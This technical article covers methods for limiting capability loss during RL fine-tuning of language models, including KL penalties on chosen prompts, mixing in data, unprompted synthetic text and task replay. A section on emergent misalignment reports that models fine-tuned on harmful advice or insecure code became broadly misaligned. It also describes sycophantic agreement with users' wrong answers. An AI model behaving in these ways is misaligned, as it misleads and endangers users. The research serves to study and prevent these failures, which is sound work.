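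A bound has to hold for every policy that training might produce, so more runs cannot establish one, however high the correlation. Proving a bound requires either measurements on T, as in the bound from Luo and colleagues, or a justified limit on how much more sensitive T is than D. There is no comparable proof for the curve in *RL's Razor*, so it is not a guarantee. A simple safety threshold would also be risky, because Qwen lost 14 points at a KL of 3.0, while GRPO on the same task gave Llama a KL of 4.1 and a loss of only 0.3 points.

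To test whether reducing KL on D also reduces forgetting, researchers need to change β and keep everything else the same. Varying the learning rate is not a substitute, because a KL penalty discourages only weight changes that alter answers on D, so it can affect which changes training makes as well as how large they are. Training under a strong penalty could therefore end with a low KL on D and more drift on T than the old curve predicts. The oracle-label experiment reduced both KL and forgetting by changing the training target, but it used a small network and no penalty.

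The direct tests of β (in *Retaining by Doing*, in work by Luo and colleagues, and on InstructGPT) gave mixed results, and none of them reports the KL on both the training prompts and the other tasks at each value of β. Those measurements would show whether a penalty that lowers the KL on the training prompts also lowers it on the other tasks, and by how much.

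## Extending the penalty or the training data to other prompts

A developer concerned about drift on Finnish or coding tasks can add Finnish and coding prompts to the KL measurement, the KL penalty or the training data. Measuring KL on these prompts takes little compute and doesn't affect training. Adding them to the penalty or the training data directly affects the policy, but takes more compute and can slow learning on the new task.

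### Measuring the KL in each domain

A separate figure for each domain takes four steps:

1. Collect prompts for code, mathematics, each language that matters and a set of rare requests, and keep them out of training.
2. Have the reference model answer every prompt, and store the answers with the log-probability it gave to each token.
3. Every few hundred training steps, run the current policy over the stored text and subtract its log-probabilities from the stored ones.
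4. Add up the differences over each response, then report the mean and the high percentiles for each domain.

Because the reference model wrote the answers, this estimates the forward KL, which the bound from Luo and colleagues requires. A check on five domains, with 500 prompts each and one 500-token answer per prompt, covers 1.25 million answer tokens. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* used 64 prompts with eight responses each per step of chat training. The responses averaged 929 tokens at the start of training, so a step had about 475,000 response tokens. The check therefore processes as much text as two or three training steps, and the policy doesn't have to generate any of it.

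A single answer gives a noisy estimate of the KL divergence on its prompt. To reduce the noise, the developer can store several answers per prompt, or compare the two models' probabilities for every possible next token instead of only the one in the text. Storing the reference model's probabilities for a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens would take about 375 gigabytes in this example, so running the frozen reference again is usually easier.

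Forward KL suits retention because it is sensitive to lost answers, but it is much less sensitive to new behaviour. Suppose the policy inserts a security flaw into 5% of its programs, which the reference did once in a million, and otherwise keeps the same relative probabilities. The forward KL is only 0.05 nats, while the reverse KL is 0.49. A developer also worried about new faults should sample some answers from the policy and measure the reverse KL on them.

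Averaging KL over all domains can hide a damaged domain, and averaging within a domain can hide damaged prompts. If 95% of Finnish prompts have a KL of 0.01 nats and the rest have 4 nats, the mean is 0.21 nats, the same as if every prompt had a KL of 0.21. The 99th percentile distinguishes the two cases, since it is 4 nats in the first and 0.21 in the second. Estimating high percentiles takes many prompts, though. A set of 100 has a 37% chance of containing no example of a problem that affects 1% of requests.

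Developers still need task scores, because a large KL may reflect harmless rewording and a small one may include a changed sign in a proof. With both measurements, a developer could also check whether the KL in a domain predicts drops in performance there better than the KL on the new task, the predictor Shenfeld and colleagues used.

### Adding a penalty on chosen prompts

Let G be the distribution of the prompts on which a developer wants to preserve the reference model's behaviour. The extended objective is

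$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim \text{policy}}\left[r-\beta\log\frac{\text{policy}(y|x)}{\text{reference}(y|x)}\right]-\lambda\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim G}\left[\mathrm{KL}(\text{reference}\,\|\,\text{policy})\right]$$

where λ sets the strength of the new penalty. At each step, the program draws one batch from D for the reward and another from G for the penalty. The reference's answers to G can come from storage, as in the measurement procedure.

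Here, the forward KL runs from the reference to the policy on other prompts, so it pulls the policy back toward its old answers. Forward KL caused more forgetting than reverse KL in the two-hump simulation from *Retaining by Doing*, but in that simulation it ran from the new task's target to the policy, as in SFT, so it pulled the policy toward the new task alone.

The penalty also differs from adding the same prompts, with answers from a dataset, to the training data. Suppose the reference answers a prompt "yes" 70% of the time and "no" 30% of the time, and the dataset's answer is "yes". Next-token training raises the probability of "yes" from the first step and keeps pushing it toward 100%. The KL penalty has no gradient at the start, because the policy and the reference are still identical, and once the policy drifts, the penalty pulls it back toward 70%.

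The difference mostly disappears if the reference itself wrote the answers. The forward KL can be written as

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{reference}\,\|\,\text{policy})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\text{reference}}[\log\text{reference}(y|x)]-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\text{reference}}[\log\text{policy}(y|x)]$$

Training cannot change the first term, so minimising the KL is the same as ordinary next-token training on answers sampled from the reference. In the example, 70% of those answers are "yes" and 30% are "no", and the gradients cancel on average until something else moves the policy.

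The amount of old data a mixture needs depends on whether the prompts show which task they belong to. In the two-hump theory of Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, SFT on a mixture with 5% old samples ends with exactly 5% of the probability on the old behaviour. That theory has no prompts, so the old and new behaviour share a single probability distribution. When prompts do identify the task, a model can give the old answer to every old prompt, even if old prompts make up only 5% of the data.

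### Keeping harmful fine-tuning narrow

Research on emergent misalignment tests these methods directly. Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful answers, such as bad medical advice, also makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. Researchers try to teach the model the narrow behaviour while keeping its other answers unchanged. Most of these experiments use SFT, so they are evidence about penalties and data mixtures more than about RL.

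In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on subtly harmful medical advice and used about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers to try to preserve its behaviour elsewhere. Mixing these examples into the training data made the model slightly less aligned on general questions. Giving them more weight helped, but the model then learned less of the medical behaviour. DPO and a KL penalty on the same examples gave the best trade-offs of the seven methods compared.

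The quality of the examples probably explains part of that gap. The answers did not come from Qwen3-8B, and some were only better than a rejected alternative. Mixing trains the model to imitate the answers and their flaws, while the KL penalty only keeps the model's token probabilities on that text close to their original values. The result improved when Azarbal and colleagues mixed in a more varied safety dataset instead.

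*In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, by Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), compares applying the KL penalty to the harmful training examples themselves with adding 5% harmless general data. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct separately on insecure code and on harmful legal, medical and security advice, with 5,400 examples in each set.

| Method | Misaligned, general questions | Misaligned, trained domain | Incoherent, general questions |
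|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.1% | 1.3% | 1.1% |
| No protection | 18.8% | 35.7% | 18.1% |
| KL penalty on the training examples | 1.6% | 19.2% | 1.3% |
| Random general data | 2.2% | 35.5% | 18.5% |
| Selected general data | 1.0% | 36.3% | 13.4% |

*Averages over the four datasets, with one run on each. The aim was a low figure for general questions and a high one for the trained domain.*

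The penalty reduced misaligned answers to general questions by 92%, although it was not applied to any general questions. This is strong evidence that a penalty on the training prompts can limit harmful drift elsewhere through the shared weights. The penalty also roughly halved what the model learned in the trained domain, so part of the reduction may have come from the model learning less.

Random general data protected the model almost as well and left the narrow behaviour intact. Azarbal and colleagues found mixing much less useful with a similar number of examples, since 5% of 5,400 is 270. The content of the added data therefore seems to matter more than its quantity.

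To select the data, Kaczér and colleagues deliberately trained misaligned models on the other domains, then chose harmless examples to which those models assigned much lower probability than the aligned model did. They also removed refusals, because adding them had led to more incoherent answers. The method worked even for insecure code, when the misaligned models had been trained only on legal, medical and security advice. But it requires knowing what sort of drift to prevent. A developer has no reason to expect a dataset built to prevent misalignment to also preserve the model's ability in Finnish.

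The penalty's effect on new-task scores depended on how far the task was from the model's existing behaviour. On algebra problems with the meanings of plus, minus, times and divide swapped around, ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% accuracy, but the penalised model scored at most 1%. On questions about Faroese texts, the penalised model scored slightly higher than the unpenalised one (44.6% versus 41.6%). A small RL test on GSM8K gave 87.7% with β = 0.1 and 90.7% without a penalty, but it used 100 test problems and three runs, so the difference could be due to chance.

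Protection from a penalty may also end when the penalty is removed. Kaczér and colleagues cite research by Soligo, Turner and others in which a KL penalty suppressed broad misalignment, but the misalignment spread after a little further training without the penalty. A developer who passes a protected model to someone else for fine-tuning therefore cannot assume it will stay protected.

### Text the model writes without a prompt

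Bansal and Sanghavi (2025), in *Context-Free Synthetic Data Mitigates Forgetting*, avoid choosing prompts. They give the original model only the start-of-text token and sample text from it. Since the original model generated this text, training on all of its tokens minimises a forward KL over everything that model might generate. Like the formulas of Korbak and colleagues, this KL contains no prompt.

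They tested the method on OLMo-1B, a model whose pretraining data is public, while fine-tuning it on mathematics. This let them compare three kinds of text by adding each to the same fine-tuning data:

| Added text | Older tasks | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, no fine-tuning | 29.5 | 1.6 |
| None | 23.6 | 29.5 |
| Original model's answers to the training prompts | 25.1 | 19.7 |
| Pretraining text | 24.7 | 15.1 |
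| Unprompted text, same amount as the fine-tuning data | 27.4 | 26.0 |
| Unprompted text, half as much | 28.2 | 29.3 |

*The column for older tasks averages common-sense, academic and reasoning tests.*

Training on the original model's answers to the maths prompts is close to a forward KL penalty on D. It prevented about a quarter of the forgetting and lowered the GSM8K score by ten points. Training on the same amount of text that the model generated without a prompt prevented about two thirds and lowered the score by less than four points. Both sets came from the original model and differed mainly in their prompts, so the result favours moving the penalty away from D. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because Bansal and Sanghavi sampled the two sets at different temperatures. The penalty on D was also at a disadvantage because OLMo-1B could hardly do mathematics, and its answers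 to the maths prompts were mostly wrong.

Pretraining text did worse than unprompted text, even though the model had originally learned from text like it. Bansal and Sanghavi suggest that pretraining text is too varied and noisy. Another possible reason is that imitating it keeps teaching the model new things, while training on the model's own text mostly leaves it unchanged. Little unprompted text was needed, since an amount equal to 10% of the fine-tuning data still gave 27.6 on the older tasks and 28.4 on GSM8K.

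A second experiment fine-tuned R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model, on medical questions. Fine-tuning alone lowered its score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 45.0 to 35.8, and adding unprompted text to the training data raised it to 51.7. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, the score fell from 49.0 to 43.4 and recovered only to 44.4. A developer who tested only mathematics would have missed the remaining loss on GPQA.

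The uneven protection is unsurprising, because the KL over whole texts still weights them by how often the original model would write them. For a question followed by an answer, it is the KL on the question plus the average KL on the answer, weighted by how likely the original model is to write each question. An English-centred model rarely starts a text in Finnish, so Finnish gets little weight. Bansal and Sanghavi also sampled each token only from the most likely options that together hold 95% of the probability. If every Finnish opening falls into the remaining 5%, no text in the dataset starts in Finnish, however many texts the model writes.

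### Replaying other tasks during RL

RL can also include other tasks with their own rewards. Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue for this in *Beyond Reasoning Gains* because a KL penalty on the current task does not guarantee that a model keeps its broader knowledge. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 70,000 image-based reasoning problems, and its performance on a perception task fell by about 7%. This shows that reasoning training can damage perception, but the run had no KL penalty, so it does not show whether a penalty on the reasoning problems would have prevented the damage.

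Their method, RECAP, adds tasks such as finding a described object in a picture and reading text in images. It then adjusts the weight of each objective, meaning each reward or supervised loss, during training:

1. For every objective, the program averages the loss over the last ten steps and over the ten steps before them.
2. It divides the older average by the newer one. The result, *c*, is above 1 if the loss has fallen and near 1 if it has stopped changing.
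3. It divides the standard deviation over all 20 steps by the sum of the two averages to get the instability, *i*.
4. It weights each objective in proportion to exp((*c* + *i*)/5), scaled so that the average weight is 1.

When an objective such as putting the answer in the right format has stopped improving and no longer fluctuates, some of its weight therefore shifts to harder objectives.

| Training | LISA | OCRBench v2 | MMMU-Pro | MathVerse |
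|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.1 | 39.5 | 25.6 | 26.3 |
| Reasoning only | 57.6 | 38.6 | 33.9 | 40.7 |
| Replay, equal weights | 65.2 | 38.1 | 31.9 | 36.1 |
| Replay, equal weights, KL penalty | 65.1 | 39.6 | 29.6 | 34.0 |
| RECAP | 67.2 | 39.7 | 34.2 | 40.8 |

*LISA tests finding objects from descriptions, and OCRBench v2 tests reading text in images. MMMU-Pro and MathVerse test reasoning.*

Replay prevented the loss on LISA in every version. Adding a KL penalty with β = 0.01 on the mixed data gave no further benefit on LISA, helped slightly with reading text and limited reasoning performance. With equal weights and no penalty, the model got slightly worse at reading text even though the replay data included that task, so including a task in training does not ensure that the model stays as good at it.

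The evidence is stronger for replay than for the reweighting rule. Phan and colleagues report an instability of about 0.3 for reasoning accuracy after 100 steps and almost none for the format reward. With both values of *c* near 1, the rule gives accuracy only 6% more weight than format. This difference might be too small to explain a gain of nearly five points on MathVerse over equal weights, and some of the gain could come from chance differences between runs.

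The rule also does little to protect a task that the model is forgetting. If an objective's average loss rises from 1.0 to 1.2, *c* is 0.83 and *i* is about 0.07, so its score is 0.90. An objective whose loss has not changed scores 1.0 and gets slightly more weight. A developer who wants to prevent forgetting might prefer to raise an objective's weight when its loss exceeds the starting value.

Replay preserves performance but not the reference model's behaviour. The model trained with RECAP was about as accurate as the model trained on reasoning alone, but it wrote about 27 words of reasoning per question, compared with 67. A KL penalty would have penalised this change if the reference model wrote long reasoning.

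InstructGPT's pretraining term was an early example of mixing other data into RL. Phan and colleagues point to a newer example, MiMo-VL, which Xiaomi trained with both verifiable and human-preference rewards across many skills. Its 7-billion-parameter RL version scored close to its SFT version on perception and robustness tests, while reasoning models built on Qwen2.5-VL generally scored below theirs. Phan and colleagues attribute this to the mixed training, but the models differ in many other ways, and Xiaomi has not disclosed how it sampled or weighted the tasks.

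### Preserving only the correct answers

A full KL penalty on chosen prompts preserves the reference model's mistakes along with its skills. CoKL, the penalty that compares only the distributions over correct answers, avoids this. In its August 2026 test, all the KL penalties covered up to 512 maths prompts while the model trained on chat, and none covered the chat prompts. The original accuracies show more clearly than the relative scale what each penalty preserved:

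| Training on chat | Maths, 0.6B | Maths, 1.7B | Maths, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before chat training | 45.9% | 58.6% | 69.8% |
| No penalty | 4.1% | 35.0% | 56.0% |
| Reverse KL | 34.4% | 41.2% | 23.6% |
| Forward KL | 35.8% | 52.1% | 62.3% |
| Training on correct reference answers | 36.8% | 52.2% | 62.2% |
| CoKL | 36.4% | 52.5% | 62.2% |

*Average accuracy on three mathematics tests.*

The last three methods preserved mathematical ability almost equally well. CoKL's advantage was mainly in chat, where it scored higher than the other two at every model size. The difference was clearest in the smallest model, where CoKL scored 74.4, forward KL 67.6, and training on correct answers 69.3. For retention alone, a developer could simply store the reference model's correct answers and train on them.

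Reverse KL failed in the 4B model even though the penalty was on maths prompts. The researchers chose the penalty's coefficient, 0.001, using the 1.7B model, so a different value might have worked better at 4B. The result still shows that covering the right prompts is not enough if the direction or strength of the penalty is wrong.

All of these penalties made training slower. The first step took 205 seconds without a penalty, 310 with forward KL and 323 with CoKL, partly because maths answers are longer than chat answers. CoKL also needs a verifier, so it can't be used for tasks such as Finnish correspondence. The reference model gets only eight attempts at each prompt, so a problem it solves 5% of the time has a 66% chance of being dropped. As a result, the penalty mostly protects what the model already does well.

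CoKL can miss a loss of skill even on the prompts it covers. In the earlier example, it stayed at zero when the probabilities of both correct solutions tripled, and it would also stay at zero if both fell to a hundredth of their original values, when the model would have almost lost the skill. In practice, when none of the policy's eight new attempts at a prompt is correct, the program only makes the stored correct answers more likely. This happened for 16% of the prompt groups in the smallest model and 3% in the largest. The researchers also tried an explicit penalty for falling below the reference's accuracy, but it did not consistently improve mathematics results and it lowered the chat scores.

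CoKL is meant to keep the reference's proportions among correct answers, but a developer may prefer to give rare solutions more weight. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) store one correct example of each distinct kind of solution that a model finds and train on them equally. They developed this method because ordinary RLVR narrows a model's range of solutions. For example, Qwen2.5-3B solved 73 of 128 Python problems in more than one way before training, but as few as 22 after one version of RLVR. Replaying the stored solutions increased accuracy and variety on new problems of the same kinds, but this experiment did not measure retention on other tasks.

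### What the new prompts leave out

One objection is that these methods cover more prompts but still leave others uncovered. A penalty on G limits only the average KL on G, and for any other task the density-ratio argument applies again with G in place of D. If G contains Finnish and code but no Faroese, the ratio for Faroese is still infinite.

The mathematics supports this objection. With rewards between 0 and 1 and λ = 1, a policy that scores at least as well as the reference on the extended objective has an average forward KL on G of at most 1 nat, and therefore a total variation of at most 0.71. Testing on fresh prompts from G after training can establish a tighter limit. But if G covers 100 tasks that don't overlap, at least one of them makes up no more than 1% of G, so the average KL on that task could be 100 times the average on G.

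Measuring or penalizing KL separately for each task solves this dilution, but the number of tasks grows quickly. Fifty languages, 40 kinds of request and three conversation lengths make 6,000 combinations, and 20 prompts for each make 120,000 prompts. Even then, the Finnish legal prompts might include none involving court judgments.

In practice, protection often extends beyond the chosen prompts because the weights are shared, but experiments suggest that it extends unevenly. Azarbal and colleagues trained a small Gemma model on greatest-common-divisor problems in which users proposed only correct answers, and the model learned to agree with wrong answers too. Examples of correcting users stopped it from agreeing with wrong answers to divisor problems only when the examples were about divisors, not when they were about capital cities.

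In a toy experiment, the same researchers taught a Gemma model to name a colour for each combination of a point and a trigger word, then reversed the colours for words about positive emotions. Accuracy on every other category of words fell to zero. They then added words from other categories, with their original colours, to the training data. Adding one word usually restored accuracy on little besides that word. Adding five words from one category, such as foods or animals, also improved accuracy on categories that had not been added. Words for negative emotions were the hardest to protect, and adding more of them rarely helped other categories.

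This experiment used an artificial task and mixed in data instead of using a KL penalty. But both Gemma experiments suggest that developers may most need to add prompts for tasks that resemble the new training but require different answers. A developer who trains on English customer service might therefore need to protect English legal advice as carefully as Finnish.
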